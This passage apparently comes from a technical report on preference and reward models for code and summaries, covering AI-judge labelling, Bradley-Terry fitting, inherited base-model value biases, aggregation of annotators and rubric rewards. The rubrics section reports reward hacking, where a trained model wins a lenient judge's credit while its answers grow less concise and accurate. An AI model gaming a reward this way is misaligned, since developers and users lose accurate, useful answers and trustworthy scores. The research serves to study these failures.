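Most of the improvement in each judge's scores came from the training based on that judge's own output. Adding the preference pairs after imitation raised the score by 1.25 points when GPT-3.5 was the judge and by 0.01 when GPT-4 was. A developer who used the same judge to label the pairs and evaluate the result would have seen a large improvement that barely appeared in the other judge's scores. Both models are very old now, but a stronger judge would not remove the problem, because its scores would also measure agreement with its own labels.

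Weyssow and colleagues did compare the judges with people. Two of the researchers graded 20 answers for each quality, and a judge counted as agreeing with them if its grade was within 2 points on a ten-point scale. On readability, GPT-3.5 agreed almost perfectly with both. On following instructions, where the judge has to work out what the user wanted, its agreement with each researcher was only about 0.3 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), while the researchers' agreement with each other was 0.57. Both researchers had helped to design the study and graded under the same set-up as the judge, so their agreement with GPT-3.5 is evidence that it could apply the criteria, but not of how many developers share those criteria.

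### Principles as a source of preferences

Labelling by written principle is older than these datasets. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in 2022 as "constitutional AI". They had a model compare two answers using a short principle, then used its choices to train a preference model to favour harmless answers. People still compared answers for helpfulness.

Developers' principles have since become much longer. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic explains its reasons at length and asks for judgement where considerations conflict. Anthropic says its models use the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. A long explanation gives a judge more guidance than a line such as "prefer the more readable code", but it also leaves more to interpretation. Two judges could follow the same document faithfully and still rank a cautious script and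 a quick one differently.

Written principles, like hand-written scores, can be inspected. Anyone can see that the CodeUltraFeedback instructions reward heavy commenting and propose a different wording. But readers can't tell from the published wording how a given model will apply it.

For summaries, AI labels have done well on average. Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google reported in 2023 that people liked summaries of Reddit posts about equally whether the training labels came from an AI judge or from people. Researchers had already written down a shared standard for that task. AI judges had little success predicting the personal choices of Cachola and colleagues' volunteers.

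### More coverage, less contact

How much the developer of a preference model loses by not asking anyone depends on the criterion. For security, the developer loses little and gains a lot, because ordinary programmers seldom notice when one piece of code is more secure than another, whereas a planted or repaired vulnerability provides a clear label every time. Users also don't want to be hacked, whether or not they mention it. Much the same is true of bugs, and of memory leaks in programs that run for months.

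Liu and colleagues also estimate that a judgement from Llama-3-70B cost about 3,500 times less than one from three developers. At that price, a team can afford to cover languages such as Ruby and C#, and kinds of code that volunteers on a voting website seldom request.

The same consistency can be misleading for readability, style and the right amount of explanation. When developers disagree about code comments, their votes record the disagreement, whereas an AI judge with one set of instructions applies the same standard to every pair. A preference model can predict the judge's labels accurately, but that accuracy reflects a uniform rule more than a shared preference, as the gap between Themis's two readability scores suggests.

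Some of the lost information about what people needed would be easy to recover. Many pull requests on GitHub link to an issue where someone describes in their own words what went wrong or what they need. That text could accompany the pair in place of an invented exam question. It would often reveal which version is better, so the pair would be a poor test of code quality, but it would preserve the fact that the shop needs its report by morning.

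## How the score is fitted and what it inherits from its base model

Developers usually turn preference pairs, whatever their source, into a score by replacing the last layer of the base model so that the model returns one number, then adjusting the model to fit the recorded choices. The base model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, and some of what it learned survives the fitting and also affects the score.

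### From a language model to one number

At each token of a text, a language model computes a list of numbers, usually a few thousand, that represents the text so far. Its last layer turns that list into a probability for every possible next token. A preference model typically computes the same kind of list but has a different last layer, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The score is the total at the last token of the code or summary being scored.

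This layer adds only about 3,000 weights to a base model with 3 billion. All the other weights start with the values they had in the base model.

For each pair, training computes a loss, a number that is low when the scores agree with the recorded choice:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), so σ of the score gap is the Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen output is preferred. The loss is 0.05 if the chosen output scores 3 points more than the other, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 3.05 if it scores 3 points less.

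### One update in numbers

Take the developer who needed duplicate customers removed by this evening and chose the nine-line script over the careful sixty-line one. Suppose the base model's list had only two numbers, one for brevity and one for caution. The short script is (1, 0) and the long one is (0, 1). The last layer currently has a weight of 0.2 for brevity and 0.7 for caution, so the short script scores 0.2 and the long one 0.7. One update then goes as follows:

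1. The gap between the chosen and the rejected script is 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5.
2. The formula gives the developer's choice a probability of σ(−0.5), or 38%, and the loss is 0.97.
3. The strength of the correction is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62, the probability that the formula had given to the wrong outcome.
4. With a step size of 0.5, each weight moves by 0.31 times the difference between the two scripts on that quality. Brevity rises to 0.51 and caution falls to 0.39.
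5. The short script now scores 0.51 and the long one 0.39. The choice has a probability of 53%, and the loss is down to 0.63.

The update raised the scores of short scripts in general and lowered those of cautious ones, regardless of who asks for them. Other pairs may move the weights back, and a real update averages over many pairs.

The base model matters because the update depends on the difference between the two lists. If both scripts have the same value for some quality, the pair can't change that quality's weight. If the base model represents two qualities with a single number, a choice based on one also counts for the other. For example, if the number for brevity is also high for code without comments, the hurried developer's choice also counts against comments. Training usually adjusts the inner layers as well as the last one, so it can learn to separate the two qualities, but it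 needs pairs in which the shorter script isn't also the one with fewer comments.

The correction shrinks as the chosen output's score rises above the other's. At a gap of 3 it is only 0.05, but it never reaches zero, so repeated training on the same pair keeps pushing the two scores apart.

### Two extra terms in Themis

This loss leaves the zero point of the scale open. Themis, the family of code preference models, adds a term that fixes it, and another meant to protect what the base model already knows. Its loss is meant to be

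loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) − λ log p(chosen) + μ (r_chosen + r_rejected)²

In the second term, p(chosen) is the probability that the model, used as an ordinary language model, would write the preferred program for the request. The term lowers the loss when that probability is high, so the model must stay able to write good code while it learns to score it. This is meant to help it handle programs unlike those in its training pairs. In the main stage of training, λ is 0.25.

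The third term keeps the two scores in a pair centred on zero. With μ at 0.001, it adds 0.049 to the loss for scores of 4 and 3, but nothing for 0.5 and −0.5, which are just as far apart. It penalizes large scores only in a loose sense, because it also adds nothing for 50 and −50.

As printed, however, the formula would reward large scores. It puts all three terms inside a bracket with a minus sign in front, and the third term has a plus sign, so the loss would fall as scores moved away from zero. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the developers describe the term as a restraint on the size of scores. When they tried setting μ to 0.1 and 0.5, the scores varied too little and accuracy fell, which a penalty on large scores would explain but a reward would not.

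Removing the extra terms lowers the 8-billion-parameter version's average accuracy on the Themis benchmark from 89.8% to 87.2%. The benchmark measures agreement with labels, so this result doesn't show whether protecting the base model's knowledge also preserves its leanings.

### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

One way to look for such leanings is to ask a question that has no correct answer and see which answers score highest. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did this with a method they call exhaustive token search. They had ten preference models from the public leaderboard RewardBench score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", then sorted the results. Six of the models came from Meta's Llama 3 family, which has about 128,000 tokens, and four from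 Google's Gemma 2, which has about 256,000. The tokens include word fragments, emoji and bits of computer code. Because the search covers every token, researchers don't have to guess in advance which answers might be revealing.

The same developer trained two of the models on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest score to "LOVE", and its other high-scoring words included "wonder", "hope" and "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own). The Llama-based model gave its top three scores to versions of "freedom" and its fourth to "LOVE". The difference is one of emphasis, but it is hard to see how identical preference data could have produced it.

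Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minorities. "Homosexuals" had the second-lowest score in the Llama-based model's entire vocabulary, just above ".assertFalse", a piece of code from a software test. Christian and colleagues suspect that the preference data caused these low scores. If a group is mentioned mainly in offensive answers that annotators rejected, training lowers the scores of words for the group as well as those of the offensive content. A strange score can therefore come from the preference data as well as from the base model, and its source can't be identified from the ranking alone.

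They also compared the scores with 1.8 million choices by about 12,500 users of EloEverything, a website where visitors pick which of two things, people or concepts they rank higher. For a random pair of items, a preference model's order matched the users' order about 65% of the time on average, while two preference models matched each other about 78% of the time. Users put "Universe" first, whereas the models placed it around 320th. "Unconditional love" came first for five of the models, and "Sports bra" for one. The site's visitors aren't representative of humanity, and they see pictures and answer a slightly different question, so the 65% is weak evidence of how wrong the models are. The higher agreement among the models is more informative, because it suggests that they share leanings that didn't come from people like the site's users.

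Word frequency may be one of them. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, even in answer to "What, in one word, is the worst thing ever?" A base model is trained mainly to predict likely words, so Christian and colleagues suspected that some of this tendency had carried over into the scores. Positive words also tend to be common, so the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. Frequency still reliably raised scores in eight of the ten models for the "worst" question, but in only two for "What, in one word, is the best thing ever?"

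The 2025 evidence that the base model shapes the scores is suggestive but weak. On its own, sharing a base model accounted for 27% of the variation in how similarly two models ranked the tokens. But models with similar positions on the leaderboard also produced similar rankings, and once the analysis included leaderboard position, the base model's contribution was small and no longer statistically significant. The effects of base model and leaderboard position are hard to separate with these ten models. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and stood near the top of the leaderboard, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion.

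### Freedom and love

A year later, much of the same team returned to the question in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), this time using word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated for studying human values. One list covers agency, the pursuit of one's own goals, with words such as "success", "skills" and "freedom". The other covers communion, or relationships with others, with words such as "love", "friends" and "support". The researchers scored these words with the same ten preference models on 54 prompts, 27 asking for the best thing and 27 for the worst.

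On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative prompts, the pattern reversed. The reversal rules out the explanation that one family gives certain words higher scores regardless of the prompt.

The effect sizes, which are the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, were between 0.40 and 0.43. If the values follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.4 means that a randomly chosen result from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. This is a moderate difference, and the groups overlap a great deal. The contrast is clearer at the top of the ranking, which matters most when developers train a policy to raise its score. Among the ten highest-scoring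 tokens, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words, such as "love", and no agency words, such as "freedom". Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3.

The 54 prompts vary little. They combine three adjectives ("best", "greatest", "most good") and their opposites with three endings such as "in the world" and three ways of asking for a single word. The result therefore doesn't depend on one exact wording, but the same lean might not appear if someone asked what makes a good job or a good neighbour.

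A second word list, based on five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. On positive prompts, which asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based ones ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. On negative prompts, which asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care reversed. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher on both kinds of prompt, which looks more like a general tendency to score those words highly than like a value.

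### The gap before preference training

If these leanings come from the base models, they should be visible before anyone fits a score. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that two small base models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. Llama ranked the agency nouns higher on positive prompts, Gemma ranked the communion nouns higher, and the negative prompts reversed the pattern. The same was true of the versions trained only to predict text, before Google and Meta trained them to follow instructions, so the companies' later training can't be the whole explanation.

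The researchers then turned the difference between the two language models into a preference model of its own. The reasoning starts from the usual training objective, the score minus the drift penalty. Solving for the best possible policy and rearranging gives

r = β log(π / π_start) + constant

where the constant depends only on the request. Any two language models therefore imply a score, namely the one that would turn the first into the second if developers trained on it. Nobody needs to have used such a score in practice. It is a way of describing how two models differ.

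Used directly, this formula gives silly results. If one model gives a nonsense token a probability of one in a billion and the other gives it one in a million, the log of the ratio is 6.9, although neither model would ever write the token. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, p and q:

score = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

The nonsense token now scores almost zero. A word scores 0.3 × 1.61, or 0.48, if one model gives it a probability of 10% and the other gives it 50%. To test the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty", and the measure identified all ten as the main change.

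For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score in the direction from Gemma to Llama, at 0.50, among more than 85,000 tokens that the two models share. "Love" was second from the bottom, at −0.39, above only the pair of asterisks that Gemma uses to print its answer in bold. The team repeated the comparison for every pairing of three Gemma 2 models with seven Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with model size. The difference is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of small models, though this part of the evidence comes from two words and one question.

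### The same pairs on different base models

The most direct evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Christian and colleagues trained preference models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same pairs, settings and standard loss. When they used about 77,000 pairs from the public Skywork collection, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 training steps, and then stopped narrowing.

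Training brought the two models' scores closer together. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for "choice" and fell for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "accuracy" and "decision". The preference data evidently implied a standard for scoring such words, and both models moved towards it but did not reach it.

The team also trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second collection, and found that more data helped. They concluded that about 100,000 pairs or more were needed to offset the difference between Llama and Gemma, and that it mattered little which collection the pairs came from. This is the most encouraging result in the paper because it suggests that enough data can shift what a preference model inherits from its base model.

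Two further results make 100,000 a poor rule of thumb. The first comes from a third base model, Qwen2.5-3B, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The preference model built on it leaned towards communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. During training on the Skywork pairs its distance from the others did not shrink and may have grown, and after 106,000 pairs from the second collection it still had not closed. (The highest-scoring answer of the fully trained Skywork version to the question about the greatest thing ever was "ERCHANTABILITY". This is a fragment of a word that appears in capitals in the warranty disclaimers of countless open-source licences, and a reminder that a search through every token also finds answers no policy is likely to give.)

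The other result concerns two published models by Rui Yang and colleagues, one built on Llama and one on Gemma. A striking gap remained between them after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. The same two models ranked "freedom" and "love" first in the 2025 study, so the best-known example of the effect may also be unusually strong. Yang and colleagues had kept the base model's last layer alongside the new one and added a term to the loss to preserve the model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its leanings too. Christian and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it by training the same models without the extra term.

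Themis uses a term of the same kind. It also has a Qwen base, though from a later generation than the one in the experiment. Its developers train it on general pairs before code pairs, which they say is partly to reduce values inherited from the base model. They report that this stage raises accuracy on code, but accuracy can't show whether the inherited values are gone. The ten models in the 2025 and 2026 studies all performed respectably on the same leaderboard but still differed in how they scored freedom and love.

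The controlled experiment may also overstate how hard these leanings are to change. The team trained with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the base model's weights fixed and learns a comparatively small set of adjustments to them. Training all the weights might have moved the models further on the same number of pairs. The base models date from 2024 and had only 2 or 3 billion parameters. Larger ones could be easier to shift, or harder, given that the gap in probabilities grew with size.

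### From one-word answers to code and summaries

Neither study tested code or summaries. Almost all the evidence consists of one-word answers to questions about the best and worst things in the world. The 2025 study also searched for longer answers, using an algorithm that swaps tokens to raise the score, and found similar patterns, but only for the same few questions. When a preference model scores a summary of a Reddit post, it can compare the summary with the post, and the policy can't earn a high score just by writing "freedom". The Llama-based model came to give "accuracy" a lower score as the greatest thing ever, but this isn't evidence that it would fail to penalise an inaccurate summary.

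It is still reasonable to expect preference models for code and summaries to inherit leanings from their base models, because developers build them in the same way, but the leanings would concern other things. A base model trained on millions of tutorials might start out favouring code with a comment on every step, and one trained on a lot of news might favour summaries that open with the main event. Christian and colleagues conclude that choosing a base model is as much a decision about values as about performance. For code and summaries that is a plausible guess, and the size of the effect is unknown.

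If the guess is right, the score should inherit least from the base model where the training pairs are plentiful and consistent. Tens of thousands of planted bugs all push the score in the same direction, and a base model's tendencies are unlikely to persist after training on them. Where the pairs don't vary in some feature, they don't show how that feature should affect the score. Liu and colleagues removed the comments from the reviewed code in their training pairs, so the way a preference model trained only on such pairs handles comments must come largely from its base model.

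The amount of data is also a concern. The human comparisons behind OpenAI's final summary model, and the much smaller sets of votes and ratings from Copilot Arena, BigCodeArena and Mokhova and colleagues, all fall short of the 100,000 or so pairs it took to offset one difference between two base models. That figure may not apply here, since a narrow task may take fewer pairs than questions about the greatest thing in the world. But the collections with hundreds of thousands of pairs, such as the one behind Themis, mostly don't come from asking people for their preferences, so the data that best reflect what developers want are also the least able to offset a base model's influence.

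The controlled experiment would be easy to repeat for code. A team could train a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same preference pairs, then have both score two versions of the Fibonacci function, one with a single comment and one with a comment on nearly every step. If the models consistently ranked such versions differently, even when the team repeated the training, the difference could not have come from the developers who supplied the preferences.

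## Merging different people and different criteria into one number

A preference model has to give each output a single score, even when annotators disagree or when one program is faster and another is easier to read. Developers seldom choose a rule for settling these conflicts, because the fitting procedure already includes one.

### Mild preferences can outvote strong ones

Suppose 100 developers compare two versions of a function. Sixty mildly prefer the version with sparse comments, which is worth 1 point more to each of them. The other forty badly need the version with full comments, perhaps because they are new to the language, and it is worth 5 points more to each of them. From these choices, the Bradley-Terry formula puts the sparse version ahead by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points. Averaged over all 100 developers, however, the full version is better by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 points.

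The fitted gap would still be 0.41 whether the forty valued full comments at 50 points or at half a point, because they would make the same choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no method that learns only from comparisons can always rank outputs by average benefit, however many comparisons it has. They trace the problem to hidden context, which includes who the annotator is, which instructions they were following, what they knew, and error.

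In their main example, a company trains a chatbot for students applying to college and asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This spares most students a minor inconvenience, but some low-income students may not find out how they could afford college.

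Averaging benefits across people assumes that 5 points for one person are five times as much as 1 point for another, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that any such comparison between people needs a justification. Asking people how much they care would also encourage them to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

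Comparisons give the same ranking as average benefit if hidden context only adds the same kind of random variation to every output. This describes occasional mistakes by tired annotators, but not a need shared by forty developers.

### A third option can change the winner

Now suppose the function comes in three versions. Version A has no comments, B has a few, and C has one on every line. Sixty percent of the developers prefer fewer comments and rank the versions A, B, C. The other 40% want some explanation without clutter and rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each version wins.

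| Version | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (no comments) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (a few) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (every line) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats both B and C in head-to-head votes. But if annotators compare all three pairs equally often, B gets the top score. With A set at 0, the best fit puts B at 0.31 and C at −1.24. These scores imply that 58% of developers prefer B to A, although only 40% do. Without C, which no developer ranks first, A would have had the top score.

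Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this holds in general. With unlimited data and all pairs compared equally often, the fitted scores rank outputs by their average win rate against the others. The Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it, produces the same order. In the best fit, each output's predicted chances of beating the others have the same total as its observed win rates. B's predicted chances are 58% against A and 82% against C, which add up to 140%, as do its observed win rates of 40% and 100%. An output with a higher score has a higher predicted total, so its average observed win rate must be higher too.

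B is a reasonable winner here because nobody ranks it last, and many people would choose it over a version that 40% like least. But the outcome depends on decisions that developers make for other reasons. If annotators compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs, A gets the top score. The OpenAI team chose its pairs of summaries without a systematic plan, and no real dataset compares every possible output with every other. So in practice, the rule for merging people's choices is an unplanned variant of the Borda count.

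The Borda count can also reward lying. If the 60% who like A best pretend to prefer C to B, the average win rates become 60% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C, and A wins. Hired annotators have little reason to do this, especially if they lose work for disagreeing with the researchers. Users of a free voting site might lie if they cared enough about the result.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a preference model that predicts a range of scores for each output. One version predicts an average μ and a spread s, and the chance that A beats B becomes

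P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A wide spread suggests that people judged such outputs in conflicting ways. Another version estimates a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores.

Cautious developers can then rank outputs by the bottom of their score range. Suppose a quick script has an average score of 1 and a spread of 1, while a careful one has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.2. The quick script has the higher average, but the careful one ranks higher when outputs are compared by the score they exceed 99% of the time. That score is 1 − 2.33 × 1 = −1.33 for the quick script and 0.5 − 2.33 × 0.2 = 0.03 for the careful one.

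The researchers tested the idea on a public Anthropic dataset. Annotators had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half, but the preference model's data didn't show which half a pair came from. The test used "jailbreaks", requests worded to trick a model into a harmful answer. The table shows how often each preference model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it picked the more helpful answer to ordinary requests.

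| Preference model | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness pairs only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness pairs only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, bottom of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking by the bottom of the range nearly halved the single score's error on jailbreaks but lowered helpfulness by 2 points. The method also detected the conflict without prior information about it. The text of the answers explained 63% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness pairs and 53% for the harmlessness pairs, but only 41% for the two sets combined.

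Even a range of scores can't show how strongly people feel. A 60:40 split between two outputs could come from a small gap in scores with little spread or a large gap with a wide spread, and only comparisons with other outputs can help to tell which. Choosing cautiously is also a value judgement, though an easy one to defend when one of the objectives is avoiding harm. For code comments, caution favours the version that the least satisfied readers dislike least, which may suit a beginners' course better than a team of experts.

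### Fitting a weight to each criterion

Another approach is to score each criterion separately, so that anyone can see how much each one counts. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, wrote questions about 13 features of an answer, such as whether it is factual, detailed enough, repetitive or too long. A language model answers each question with a number r, and the preference model adds the numbers up:

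score = λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + … + λ₁₃r₁₃

The researchers fitted the weights λ to recorded choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. This requires fitting about a dozen numbers, compared with billions in an ordinary preference model. When GPT-3.5 answered the questions, the largest weights were 0.246 for helpfulness, 0.235 for detail and 0.187 for factuality.

One of their examples shows why the separate scores are useful. Someone asks about the history of the Mona Lisa. One answer correctly attributes it to Leonardo da Vinci, and the other says that Gian Lorenzo da Sica painted it in the late 18th century. On a scale where 0 is average, both answers got 1.90 for detail. The correct answer got 1.69 for factuality, while the false one got 0.28, which is still above average. On the three heaviest features together, the correct answer leads by 0.52 points, which corresponds to a 63% chance that a person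 would prefer it. An ordinary preference model could overrate the false answer just as easily, but nobody could trace the error to factuality from its single score.

To test the method, Go and colleagues had each preference model pick the best of 16 answers by a small language model. Claude 2, an AI judge, then compared each pick with a random answer from the same 16. It preferred the pick 81% of the time when GPT-3.5 had scored the features, 74% when a much smaller model had scored them, and 59% when the pick came from an ordinary preference model built on that smaller model. On a second dataset, the figures were 67%, 58% and 56%, and the difference between the last two could be due to chance. No people judged the answers, so the results show that one AI's criteria predicted another AI's choices.

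The weights are also less informative than they look. The heaviest feature in the GPT-3.5 version is "helpfulness", which is close to the overall judgement that the method was supposed to break down. Each weight also combines the choices of all the annotators. If half of them want more detail and half want less, the weight for detail comes out near zero, as it would if nobody cared about detail.

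### Naming the criterion in the prompt

Paul and colleagues let users of their code preference model, Themis, choose the criterion. About 65% of the training examples came with an instruction naming one criterion, 20% with a list of all five, and 15% with neither. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter version's percentage accuracy on their benchmark.

| Training and use | All pairs | Speed | Readability | Security |
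|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without criteria in the prompt | 87.88 | 80.83 | 82.05 | 91.93 |
| Full model, all criteria listed | 88.16 | 81.13 | 82.52 | 91.42 |
| Full model, relevant criterion named | 89.78 | 83.65 | 86.06 | 93.34 |

Listing all the criteria hardly helps, because the model still has to infer which one decides the pair. Naming the deciding criterion helps most when it is readability. The overall gain is small, probably because most pairs differ mainly on one criterion and the model can often identify it. The benchmark therefore shows that Themis can judge by readability when instructed to, but provides little evidence of how it would weigh readability against speed.

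The researchers also trained five models, each on one criterion, and merged them into one. The merged model's accuracy was 77.07%, more than 10 points below that of the model trained without criteria in the prompt. The researchers suspect this happened because the five models had learned to score on very different scales.

Adding up separate scores would raise a similar problem. The Bradley-Terry formula produces large score gaps where labels are consistent and small ones where people disagree. If 95% of labels favour the more secure of two programs, the gap is 2.9 points. If 60% favour the more readable one, it is 0.4 points. In a simple sum, security would count about seven times as much as readability because people agree about it more. Security may well deserve more weight, but a trivial criterion would get the same weight if people agreed about it as much.

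### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric can list a dozen criteria written for a single request. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, rubrics make reinforcement learning possible on tasks where no program can check the answer, and they add detail on tasks where a program can.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, working from reference answers. Each rubric has 7 to 20 yes-or-no items, and an AI judge decides which of them an answer meets. The reward is the weighted share:

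reward = (total weight of the items met) / (total weight of all items)

A unit test is a rubric with one item. The researchers set the weights by hand, at 1.0 for an item labelled essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

These numbers determine which script scores higher when criteria conflict. Suppose the rubric for the script that removes duplicate customers has one essential item, removing every duplicate, and two important ones, backing up the table and listing the records before deleting them. A script that makes the backup and the list but misses some duplicates scores 1.4/2.4, or 0.58. A script that removes every duplicate but skips the backup and the list scores 1.0/2.4, or 0.42. The two important items together outweigh the essential one, which few people would expect from the word "essential".

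The researchers also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall grade. This worked better than the weighted sum, but it hides the trade-offs again, because the judge decides how much each item counts. In a test on medical conversations, a model trained this way scored 35.9%, compared with 31.7% when the judge graded against a reference answer and 23.9% when it had neither rubric nor reference. Rubrics written by people did about as well as the machine-written ones, at 34.8%. In a separate comparison, using the same general criteria for every question did worse than writing a rubric for each one, which suggests that much of what makes an answer good is specific to the request.

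The training judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model that also graded the main results. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), a team that includes some of the same researchers, later found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this judge is lenient. Early in training on medical questions, three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of the items it had newly credited. By the end, they unanimously rejected 65%.

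Training with a more reliable judge didn't solve the problem. After a model was trained this way on medical questions, the three strong judges preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when they followed the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

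Mahmoud and colleagues think the structure of rubrics helps explain this. In the rubrics they analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could ramble or mislead, so rubrics can favour completeness over brevity even if nobody holds that preference. The evidence is a correlation, and AI judges supplied both sets of verdicts, so human readers might not have disliked the longer answers as much.

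Researchers have begun to use rubrics for code as well. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), an AI agent explores a project as it stood before a change and writes the rubric from the problem statement. The eventual human patch affects only the approximate number of rubric items, so the rubric should be less likely than a test to require one contributor's solution. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) grades both how an agent works and what it produces. Its rubrics can reward an agent for editing the expected files and for staying within a reasonable number of steps.

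*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) tells the rubric writer not to create separate items for formatting, comments or cleanup, and to count them only if they create a concrete risk to the task. But the CodeUltraFeedback instructions reserved the top readability grade for code with comprehensive comments. Each rule is sensible for some purpose, but two developers who trained on different rules would get different standards for comments without consulting any programmers. *Open Rubric System* (2026) at least makes such choices easier to find, by putting the principles behind its rubrics into an explicit "meta-rubric".

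### Standards for a role instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers should stop treating preferences as the target. They argue that annotators judge whether an output meets a standard, such as being helpful or harmless, and rarely say what they would like for themselves. The annotators of the Reddit summaries, for instance, applied a list of six qualities that the researchers wrote. Annotators' choices are therefore evidence about a standard, and the important question is whether that standard suits the job.

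Counting choices can lead to the wrong standard. In one of the paper's examples, most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. A majority vote would approve it, although the copyright holders have a reasonable objection. Similarly, if most annotators don't notice a slur against a minority, they outvote those who do.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow norms that fit its role and that the people it affects have agreed on. This lets the method of merging judgements vary by case. Copyright holders might get a veto. For harmful content, developers might ask the people most at risk, or give all the weight to the strongest objection. A flat-hunter could then object to a script that marks down applicants for a year of illness, even if every developer who saw it was satisfied. A coding assistant might have a norm against irreversibly deleting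 customer data, which would favour the sixty-line script no matter how rushed the developer was.

The main theoretical argument for adding up preferences comes from the economist John Harsanyi, and the paper sets it out before rejecting it. Suppose that each person's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, that the AI system's do too, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the system must then be maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities:

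U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Anyone who rejects the sum has to reject one of the theorem's assumptions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption that a single scale can represent each person's values, and they doubt that utilities are comparable between people. The theorem also assumes that everyone has the same factual beliefs. These are good reasons not to treat the sum as compulsory, but they don't show that it is a bad approximation for something as limited as code comments.

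People disagree about norms too. If 60% of a project's maintainers want one rule about comments and 40% want another, someone still has to merge their views. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the maintainers negotiate instead of just counting votes, and that different systems follow different norms, so that fewer disputes need a single answer. This is realistic for code, since many projects already have their own style guides, but harder for a general assistant used by everyone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest some qualities of a good assistant, such as respecting people's autonomy, but leave the final list for society to decide.

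Developers who train on norms still need a single number. They have to turn each norm into comparisons, written principles or rubric items, and then decide how much weight to give each one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see some current methods, including constitutional AI, as steps in the right direction. Their proposal would change whom developers consult and what they ask much more than it would change the mathematics.

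### A score for each person or a shared standard

If sixty developers want sparse comments and forty want full ones, a coding tool could give each developer the style they prefer. Once the preference model takes the user's identity as an input, that part of the context is no longer hidden. Nobody has to compare how strongly different people feel, and users gain nothing by misreporting their preferences, because their choices affect only their own results. Readers in Cachola and colleagues' study mostly preferred summaries tailored to them, which is evidence that people would notice the benefit.

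Getting enough data from each person is difficult. Go and colleagues found that their small set of weights became stable after about 500 comparisons. Developers in Liu and colleagues' study spent 7.8 minutes on each pair of programs, and at that rate 500 comparisons would take one person 65 hours. A practical system would have to start from shared weights and adjust them for each person, or let users state what they want.

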